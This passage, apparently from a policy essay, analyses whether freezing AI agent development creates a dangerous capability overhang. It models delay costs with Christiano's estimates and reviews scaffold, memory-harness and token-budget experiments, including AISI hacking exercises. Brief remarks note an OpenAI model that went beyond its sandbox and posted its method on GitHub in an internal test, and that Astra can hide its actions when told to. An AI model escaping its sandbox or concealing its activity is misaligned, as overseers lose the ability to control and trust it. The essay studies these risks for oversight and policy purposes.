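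Gradual deployment can also make businesses dependent on agents. Suppose the cinema chain dismisses everyone who knew how to take bookings without the agent. If the agent then becomes dangerous, the chain can switch it off only by closing the box office. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but those pauses were easier because customers did not yet rely on that model. The chain could keep and practise a manual procedure, but few businesses will do so unprompted, because they would have to pay for it even in years when nothing went wrong.

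### Whether the warning comes in time

Weak agents may not fail in the way that strong ones will. When OpenAI's earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. Anyone who had watched them for years might have concluded that agents respect a sandbox, when these agents gave up too soon to test it. Defenders of gradual deployment can answer that OpenAI still found the problem in limited use, before expanding access. That answer is fair as long as the steps are small and the failures visible, but it is weaker for agents that can hide what they are doing, and Astra has some ability to do that when told to. A warning also does not guarantee an adequate response, since OpenAI published these lessons in the same month as the Hugging Face breach.

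People may also adapt more slowly than AI improves. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", so releasing a system does not by itself make people adapt to it.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a new capability's first appearance in a leading AI system and its spread to many others. The buffer exists because the first system to do something is usually expensive and later ones are cheaper. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has recently fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $4,000 when a model first does it would cost $100 after one year and $2.50 after two. Other things also slow the spread of a capability, but a buffer that depended on cost alone would be short.

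*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) discusses how society can use such time to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or remedy the damage. If agents can find security flaws, for example, defence includes repairing important software before everyone has such an agent. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Limiting access could help society adapt if people use the time to repair the flaws that Astra finds.

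A halt on agents could shorten the buffer or remove it. If strong models are already in wide use when the halt ends and need only a scaffold to become strong agents, thousands of people could build them in the same month, and defenders would have no head start. If a strong agent also needs expensive training, fewer organisations could make one at first, and some of the buffer would remain.

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accept that society may need more time than the pace of development allows. They want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work and society's defences fall behind. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because people had been driving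 for decades before most cars had seatbelts.

### Development, release and permission

"Gradual deployment" can mean developing agents in modest steps, releasing them to the public in stages or widening their permissions gradually, and a company decides each of these separately. OpenAI now treats research, internal use and outside use as separate stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. It says that frontier training should be done without live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well.

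Keeping the harm from failures small depends mainly on gradual development. The model that posted its method on GitHub did so in an internal test, before any public release. Release adds a wider range of situations, since customers will use an agent in ways that the developer's staff would never think of. Tight permissions help to limit the harm from the resulting failures.

Developers can learn to supervise agents in-house, but the cinema manager needs a public release before she can practise. The agent's permissions then need to widen slowly. If she always approves every step, she will learn what the agent proposes but not how it behaves unattended. But if she lets it do everything on the first day, it may lose the booking records before she has learned to supervise it.

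Institutions need evidence they can trust, and outside assessors can provide it without the agent being released. One commenter on Christiano's post thought it was clearly useful to test, under controlled conditions, an agent that somebody would soon build anyway, but probably a bad idea to build a better agent for the test than outsiders would have tried to build. Public release may still persuade more people than a test report, because they can see for themselves what the agent does.

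Developers can reach a given ability with weaker models by working on agents early and limiting which models go inside them, without releasing anything. Someone could therefore oppose selling agents to the public and still accept much of the case for building them gradually. That case is strongest against a halt that stops developers from building agents even in-house.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, also proposes limits on development itself, including on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and perplexity would be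 one of the measures used to set that threshold.

Perplexity is a property of the underlying model, regardless of its scaffold, so the proposal would restrain the models themselves, which can keep improving if only agency is delayed. If developers stopped at a threshold until their monitoring was good enough, agents could catch up with the models while people could still read much of their reasoning. Rivals would have to stop too, and Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

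## What a delay gains and costs, in numbers

Delaying agents adds time now but may take some away later, when the agents catch up with the models. In 2023, Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would later slow it by about half a day, because developers would already have used up some of the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is about twice as useful for technical work on their risks as a day in 2023, because researchers will then be able to study something closer to the real danger.

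Running his estimate backwards gives the value of a delay. Holding agents back by one day gains a day now and costs c days later. If a later day is worth v times as much as a present one, the delay is worth, in present days,

1 − cv

With Christiano's central guesses, c = 0.5 and v = 2, the net gain from a delay is zero. If the delay loses only a fifth of a day later (c = 0.2), the net gain is 0.6 of a day. At c = 0.9, there is a net loss of 0.8 of a day. A delay can therefore look good or bad within his range for c.

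The value of v is no more certain. Christiano thought a day of work on policy in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several further doublings. Two more doublings would make v equal 4, and a one-day delay at c = 0.5 would then lose a full day on net. The delay would avoid a loss only if c were 0.25 or less.

He based his view of c on where companies spent their money. They were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, a little extra money would improve agents a lot, and that money would come sooner or later. A field that already gets heavy investment has less room to expand, so its c is lower. He put c at zero for AI as a whole, because moving everything forward by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. By the same reasoning, delaying everything by a day gains a whole day, while delaying only agents gains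 less.

There is little evidence on c. A researcher at AI Impacts replied to a similar claim by Christiano with unpublished data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. If that holds for agents, c is close to zero and a delay keeps nearly everything it gains. But the dataset was small, and the researcher said the statistics were not remotely rigorous.

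Critics of overhang arguments object that the later speed-up is a second-order effect and shouldn't outweigh the first-order effect, the delay itself. The speed-up does sometimes outweigh the delay, but only when cv is greater than 1, so anyone who relies on this should give some reason to think the product is that large.

Christiano tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents was good on balance, partly because he expected their reasoning to be readable, but he was ambivalent because faster progress would also draw more investment into AI. He strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, because other researchers were already looking for the same improvements and a safety researcher who joined them would make little difference.

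### What Christiano thought by late 2026

By late 2026 Christiano believed the danger was much closer. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He wanted AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models' weights and their research secrets. The host's introduction to Christiano's lectures that month, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), summarizes his advice as that AI development should probably slow down now, until developers and governments are able to slow it later, when doing so matters most.

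This is more consistent with his 2023 estimate than it may seem, because he was now talking about AI progress in general, for which he had put c at zero. Even in 2023 he had said that if existing models could transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, from the same year, he wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk further, though with major drawbacks.

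The biggest change is probably in v. In 2023, the valuable later days seemed to be years away. If superintelligence could be a year away, today is already one of those valuable days, and v is closer to 1. At v = 1, a delay gains between a tenth of a day (at c = 0.9) and a whole day (at c = 0) across Christiano's range. This is an inference from his numbers, but it fits his new advice.

He also told Patel that slowing down during a rapid acceleration would be "very costly and painful", partly because thieves might steal a powerful system while its developer was holding it back. A late day of delay may be worth twice as much as an early one, but counting on it is a bad plan if nobody can slow down by then.

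### A two-year freeze

Christiano's estimate is about a single day, but proposals to hold agency back usually involve years. A simple calculation can illustrate what a long freeze could do. The example is invented and is not a forecast or a published model.

Suppose potential agent ability, meaning what the current underlying model could do as a well-built agent, doubles every d months. Existing agents start at that potential, so there is no overhang yet. Developers then freeze agency for T months while the models keep improving at their usual pace. When the freeze ends, agents catch up at a steady rate over τ months.

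By the time they have caught up, T + τ months have passed and potential ability has doubled (T + τ)/d times. The agents made none of those doublings during the freeze, so they must make all of them in τ months. Without a freeze they would have made 1/d doublings a month. The ratio between the two rates is

[(T + τ) / dτ] ÷ [1 / d] = 1 + T/τ

The speedup during catch-up doesn't depend on the doubling time d. If agents catch up in 6 months after a 24-month freeze, they improve 5 times as fast during those months as they would have without the freeze, because they make 30 months of progress in 6. If catching up takes 24 months, they improve only twice as fast. The speedup depends heavily on the catch-up time τ, which can be estimated only from evidence about how developers add agency.

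Agents eventually catch up to where they would have been without the freeze, but they never get ahead of it. The freeze changes how long people have with agents at each level. The table follows agents that begin with a time horizon of one hour, with d = 6, T = 24 and τ = 6.

| Time horizon | Month reached without a freeze | Month reached with a freeze | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
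| 4 hours | 12 | 26.4 | 14.4 |
| 8 hours | 18 | 27.6 | 9.6 |
| 16 hours | 24 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| 32 hours | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The freeze delays weak agents much more than strong ones. Suppose that four-hour agents fail in ways that give useful warning, and sixteen-hour agents can do serious harm. Without a freeze, people have 12 months to act on the warning before the danger arrives. With one, the danger arrives nearly 5 months later, but people have only 2.4 months to act. A comment under *AI pause will likely backfire* describes a milder form of this pattern for slowdowns in general. Progress may partly catch up afterwards, so powerful AI arrives later but "crunch time is shortened".

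In Christiano's terms, the freeze adds 24 months while agents have a one-hour horizon. The later climb to sixteen hours then takes 4.8 months instead of 24, a loss of 19.2 months, so c is 19.2/24, or 0.8. If later months are worth twice as much as early ones, each month of the freeze produces a net loss worth 0.6 of an early month. If the danger begins at four hours instead of sixteen, c is only 0.4, and each month of the freeze produces a net gain worth 0.2 of an early month. If the danger begins at 32 hours or more, c is 1, and the freeze only replaces late months with the same number of early ones.

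This calculation is less favorable to delay than Christiano's estimate, whose range stopped at 0.9, because it assumes agents recover all the lost ground within τ months. Christiano thought progress on agents depended partly on the passage of time, however much developers spent. If so, some of the delay would last beyond τ months.

### Slowing the models as well

The jump shrinks if the models also slow down. Let s be the speed of model progress during the freeze, as a fraction of its normal speed, and suppose it returns to normal afterwards. When the agents have caught up, they have made sT + τ months' worth of progress in τ months, so they rise

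1 + sT/τ

times as fast as normal. With the same 24-month freeze and 6-month catch-up, models at full speed (s = 1) give a factor of 5. At half speed the factor is 3, and the agents end up 12 months behind where they would have been. If the models stop completely, the factor is 1. There is no jump, and the agents remain 24 months behind.

For any level of ability that agents reach after catching up, c equals s, the models' speed during the freeze as a fraction of their normal speed. The freeze adds T months at the start and takes sT months from the period that follows. Each month of freeze is therefore worth 1 − sv, where v is the value of a later month relative to an early one. If later months are worth twice as much, the freeze is worthwhile only when the models slow to less than half their normal speed. Holding back agency is least favourable when the models keep improving at full speed.

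Most of the slowdowns proposed in late 2026 were aimed at the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for companies to improve AI models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. In the terms of the calculation, Amodei wants s below 1 and Lifland wants it close to 0, with agents slowing down too.

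Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a blunder because AI progress would later resume from a worse position. He is more hopeful about "pacing", in which people choose the speed of development according to how well they can cope with it. The calculation supports his worry only when a pause is incomplete. If chip production and algorithmic progress continue, s is in effect above zero during the pause, and developers can train a much stronger model as soon as the pause ends, even though nobody released a new one in the meantime. This may be why Christiano specified a pause that included hardware.

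Any overhang from before the freeze adds to the jump. If agents start g months behind their potential, the factor becomes 1 + (g + sT)/τ. With a starting gap of 6 months and a catch-up time of 6 months, agents would improve twice as fast as normal after a complete halt (s = 0). They would improve just as fast without a halt if somebody closed the gap in 6 months, so the halt only postpones this jump.

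### Four policies compared

The table shows results for four policies, again assuming a one-hour horizon at the start, a doubling time of 6 months, a 24-month delay and 6 months to catch up. In the last row, the developer keeps improving agents in-house, then releases increasingly strong ones over 6 months.

| Policy | Developers' agents at month 24 | Public's agents at month 24 | Public's agents at month 30 | Speed of the public's rise, months 24 to 30 |
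|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual agents | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | normal |
| Agency delayed alone | 1 hour | 1 hour | 32 hours | 5 times normal |
| Models and agency both delayed | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | normal |
| Agents built in-house, released late | 16 hours | 1 hour | 32 hours | 5 times normal |

Gradual deployment gives everyone two years of practice with stronger agents, but also exposes them to the harm those agents cause. Delaying agency alone avoids that harm for a while, but when the delay ends, neither the developers nor the public has experience with agents stronger than those they had at the start. The delay could still be worthwhile if researchers use it well or if catching up takes years.

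Delaying the models along with agency is the only one of the four options that leaves the world with weaker agents at month 30. It gives the most time and avoids a sudden jump in agent capability. It also gives up the most benefit, since people go without two years of progress in useful models as well as useful agents, and it needs the widest agreement among developers.

If a developer builds agents in-house and releases them late, only the public experiences a sudden jump in capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count holding finished models back for testing as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast inside the company. But the developer can decide how quickly the public catches up, provided that nobody else releases a similar agent first. If it spread the releases over 24 months, the agents available to the public would improve at twice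 the normal speed instead of five times.

Theft could take that choice away. Christiano's worry about thieves applies here because the stronger the agent a company holds back, the more it is worth stealing. But Zvi (2026) argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that no company could protect a model from a state once the model runs on cloud providers' computers around the world, whereas a model kept in-house has at least some chance. Late release may therefore be safer against theft than early release, even though a theft would end the delay abruptly.

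### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is that agents help build better models. Freezing agency would therefore slow model progress too, so s would fall below 1 even if nobody restrained the models directly. Christiano, whom Zvi quotes, says the data are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, METR studied the acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI.

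Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of the effect. If progress has doubled in speed and AI supplied 80% of the increase, taking the AI away would leave progress at 1.2 times its original speed, or 0.6 of its current speed. With s = 0.6, the jump after a 24-month freeze falls from 5 times normal speed to 3.4 times, and the agents end up nearly 10 months behind where they would have been. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the help comes from models answering questions, which a freeze on agents would allow. METR's figure is also a guess about one company and relies on data that outsiders can't see. The estimate doesn't apply to a developer that keeps using agents in-house.

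Strong agents could also make the end of a delay more dangerous. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports Christiano's view that full automation of AI research could bring more progress on algorithms in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind current language models. If a freeze ended with models already able to automate this research, developers might go from little automated research to a great deal within one catch-up period. Noahpinion also collects reasons for doubt, including that AI research has diminishing returns and that AI has so far automated only short pieces of it.

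The calculation assumes a steady pace before and after the delay. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees "really no evidence" that progress will slow within four years and thinks it could speed up a lot. Catch-up is unlikely to be steady either, because developers would probably make the easiest improvements first. Agents would then improve fastest in the first weeks, when people had the least experience with them.

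Companies would lose revenue by not selling agents, and this would also lower s. How much s falls depends on whether investors expect the delay to end.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has stopped work on agents or is building them in-house. A government might plan for a six-month catch-up and then discover that a finished agent already exists. It could avoid this mistake by inspecting what developers are training as well as what they sell.

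The calculation also treats all developers as one. When one company stops, its rivals may continue, but not always at full speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. They learn from it partly by training on American models' outputs and copying methods that have already succeeded. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. This is a stronger argument for delaying releases than for freezing agency alone, because rivals can add their own agency to a model that is already public.

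Agents may also become dangerous only once they pass some threshold. A doubling of the time horizon from 8 hours to 16 might only let an agent finish longer repairs, while the next doubling lets it break into a company and cover its tracks. The calculation treats the two doublings as equal. Nobody knows where such thresholds are, or whether a time horizon is a good way to find them, so a government can't use the months in the table to work out how long it has before agents reach one.

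Published trends in time horizons can't be used for d, because they measure models working as agents, usually inside scaffolds. Agents have improved through better scaffolds and more training on long tasks as well as through better underlying models. Suppose measured horizons double three times a year, and one of those doublings comes from work on agency. Better models then account for two doublings a year, so the doubling time from models alone is 6 months, not 4. Using the 4-month figure for d would count progress in agency as though it had continued during a freeze on agency.

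The mistake would change how much agents improve after a delay, but not how many times faster than normal they improve, because the doubling time, d, cancels out of that ratio. Over a 24-month freeze, agents' potential ability would grow 64-fold with a doubling time of 4 months, but only 16-fold with one of 6 months. To separate progress in the model from progress in the software around it, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the software.

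## Experiments that change the agent software and keep the model fixed

The simplest experiment of this kind runs one model on the same tasks in two different scaffolds. The model's weights stay the same, so if it solves more tasks in the second scaffold, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, some of its ability went unused in the first. Researchers can also keep the scaffold fixed and raise the model's computing budget, usually measured in tokens.

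The difference is only a lower bound on what the worse set-up left unused, because a third one might beat both. In the invented cinema example, comparing the tester's crude scaffold (30 repairs) with the best agent on sale (50) would give a gap of 20 repairs, half the tester's true elicitation gap. The comparison would not measure the agency overhang, which is the further 20 repairs between 50 and 70. To detect that overhang, somebody has to build an agent better than any on the market, and even then they can measure only the part they managed to close.

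### What scaffolds were worth up to 2025

Ten extra points on a maths test may be a bigger achievement than ten on a quiz, which makes it hard to compare techniques that researchers tried on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score once it has the technique, and the same kind of model would need compute C′ to reach that score without it. The gain is then

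C′ / C

Toolformer is a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

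Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the compute used for the original training, though one method that relied on a carefully cleaned dataset took about 10%. There was only one usable comparison for agents. The LATS scaffold improved performance on HumanEval as much as using more than 10 times the training compute would, with no extra training, but it took about 80 times as much compute to run. Aschenbrenner's hypothetical overhang was equivalent to using about 1,000 times the training compute. That is much more than LATS showed, but HumanEval consists of short programming problems that don't require an agent to stay coherent for a month.

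Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. A large gain can also be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 times on following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. That technique, like Toolformer, changes the model's weights, so it doesn't test software alone. The observation most relevant to the overhang argument is that many techniques started to work only once models were large enough. A scaffold that is nearly useless today might help a lot with the next model, and unused ability could build up without anyone noticing. But Davidson and colleagues had no data on how the gains change as models grow.

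The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the gap between the strongest models in a minimal loop and the best agents built by outside developers. It measures both on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the minimal loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. By the latest tests in the report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the gap had started to narrow. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had too few hard tasks left, or outside developers hadn't yet caught up with the newest models.

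### Three scaffolds and five models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a nearly pure version of this experiment and registered his predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require them to browse the web, read files and combine what they find. He used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and planned three attempts per question for each combination of model and scaffold.

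One scaffold, ReAct, is the ordinary loop of thinking, acting and looking at the result. Another uses the same model in turn as a planner that writes the next steps, an actor that carries them out, and a rater that checks the answer and can send the work back for a new plan. In the last, the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then executes it from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.

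| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs dropped | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline figure of 28 points excludes 314 faulty runs, all of them in the two planning scaffolds. These runs broke down because Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's own programming kit couldn't read. If they count as failures, Opus goes from 56% in ReAct to 70% in the three-job scaffold. If they are left out, it reaches 84%. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. The fault struck after the scaffold had cleared earlier web addresses out of the context, which happens in long runs. Long runs are more likely to be on hard questions,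 which Opus might have failed anyway.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, with the faulty runs dropped, the prediction held within Anthropic's family, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of all. He concludes that the elicitation gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". If he is right, delaying agency would leave more and more ability unused as models got better.

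But his result relies heavily on ReAct, which had different tools. ReAct came with a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so only those two are directly comparable. The difference between them, calculated from Starace's Level 2 counts without the faulty runs, was 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the pattern he originally predicted. (It was 11 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5, so the pattern may not hold outside Anthropic's models.) Opus's 28 points may therefore come largely from the tools. This makes little difference to the overhang argument in general, because anyone can swap a tool as easily as a prompt, but it weakens the claim that stronger models leave more capability unused.

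There are other reasons for caution. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, and a scaffold that makes a model plan in writing may be replacing some of that reasoning. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. He worked alone on a tight budget and twice ran out of Anthropic credit partway through. Another of his predictions, that planning first would help most on questions with files to read, failed outright.

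### Same accuracy at a hundredth of the price

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined cost as well as accuracy, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results for 18 models on tests ranging from programming to web browsing. The leaderboard usually runs a model both in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the particular test.

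In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance normally falls about 10-fold a year, so changing the scaffold could reduce the price as much as two years of progress would. Price matters here because an expensive ability can go unused as easily as a hidden one. The cinema's manager would probably call a programmer if an agent charged $500 to repair a ticketing fault, but she would use an agent with the same model if it charged $5.

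The benefits were very uneven. On GAIA, a change of scaffold made some models both cheaper and more accurate and made others worse. If one model beat another in the first scaffold, the chance that it also did so in the second was only about 58%. Across the leaderboard, such mixed results were roughly as common as changes that helped every model. The specialised scaffolds may also owe part of their advantage to being designed around the test. (Claude Opus carried out the data analysis and reviewed it, under the researchers' guidance, which is another reason to treat the post as the first pass its authors call it.)

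Gundlach and colleagues say that they don't have enough data over time to judge how scaffolds have improved or how much room is left. The overhang argument needs such data because it is about growth in the gap, which a single measurement can't show. A 20-point gap could have stayed the same for three years, which would make it an inefficiency, or it could have grown from 5 points to 10 to 20, which would make it something like a stored-up jump in capability.

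### How much is chance?

Agents don't do the same thing every time, so an unchanged agent can score differently from one run to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which one agent's scores differed by up to 6 points across ten runs. Starace repeated his questions to allow for this variation, but many published comparisons rely on a single run of each scaffold.

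Liu and Han compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use: Claude Code and OpenCode, which are full products, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On 45 difficult software repairs, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds.

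A few pairings of scaffold and model did affect scores. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, apparently because it does not prompt the model to continue when a long reply gets cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Otherwise the scaffolds differed mainly in token use, and for one model the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

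In a side experiment, they ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and it solved the same number of the 45 tasks, give or take one, as it did in the current version. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of another scaffold, which brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. If this holds more widely, a ban that stopped work on scaffolds but let companies keep training models to act would barely delay AI agency and would create almost no overhang, because each new model would work well in the old software.

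Scaffolds matter much less in this experiment than on the leaderboard. The three tested here are all competent, and programmers have been using them for some time, whereas very large gaps often come from something broken or missing. In one comparison that Liu and Han describe, the same scaffold went from 19% to 73% when the researchers connected it properly to the test. Such failures resemble the ones METR calls spurious, which a little work can fix, after which further refinement improves results much less. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model, it lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and improved slightly in the two fuller scaffolds. Starace also switched off reasoning, so the gaps in that experiment might well have been smaller with it on.

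An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares two scaffolds for Claude Opus on 80 private tasks and reports an overall difference of only 1.25 points. One scaffold scored 9 points lower than the other on the 61 repository tasks but nearly 24 points higher on the 19 contest problems. The sample was too small to confirm either difference, but a company that does only one kind of work could see an effect much larger than the average.

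*Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can write scaffolds themselves, as Ladish imagined in 2023, and finds that they can write usable ones. The scaffold that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scored 0.03 higher than Claude Code on a scale from 0 to 1, but a single extra success accounts for the whole lead. With GLM 5.3 running inside them, GPT-6.1 Sol's scaffold scored 0.44 and DeepSeek's scored 0.09. With MiniMax M3, they scored 0.07 and 0.37. So a developer with no scaffold after a freeze could get a first one from a model within the day, but would still have to test whether it suited the model they wanted to run in it.

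### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

ARC-AGI-3 drops an agent into small, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores it by how efficiently it solves them compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms, lets a model carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long.

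The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. With both scaffolds at the "max" setting, the gap was 36 points, and it was wider at each of the other five settings. At "high", for instance, Astra scored 54.8% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the better one, and at "low" it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used about half as many tokens with the better one.

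OpenAI had seen a similar gain in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on the same two kinds of memory. Without them, the model had to work out each game again after every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

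This result is a very clear example of a sudden jump from better software, since only the settings changed, but it is weak evidence about how quickly a passive model could be turned into an agent, because the experiment did not do that. OpenAI says that it trains its models with these settings on. The Standard harness removed a memory that the models were trained with, and the other harness restored it.

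The episode also shows how easily people confuse progress in software with progress in models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Switching from Sol to Astra in that harness therefore added about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness added about 37 more.

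### Larger budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens fails a task it might have finished with more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study with the security firm Irregular, AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at its hacking exercises. On about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only after using more than 10 million. Such a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so almost anyone who can get the model to attempt the task can afford this extra capability.

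AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon on these exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14, at a success rate of 80%. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress.

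Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that unused ability grows as models improve. A government that tested agents only on small budgets would underestimate their abilities by more each year. However, this result is about limited spending on agents that already exist, which is different from a ban on agency.

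The technical paper behind some of these results, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. It ran six models in one simple scaffold on five tests outside hacking, and compared the token budgets other evaluators normally use with much larger ones. The larger budgets raised scores by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions from many fields. But the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The gain was 0.3 points on both the medical test HealthBench and the software test SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so larger budgets may have had little room to help there.

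In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right and let it try again. Users often can't provide this feedback, because they don't know the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with the feedback and 8.3 without it. However, the scaffold was deliberately plain, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can get from a model.

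In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. At the largest budgets, a longer run helped less than spending the same tokens on separate attempts. However, someone or something then has to pick the right attempt. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten models, agents were poor at choosing among their own attempts, and longer runs reached a plateau.

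### Agents compared with agents

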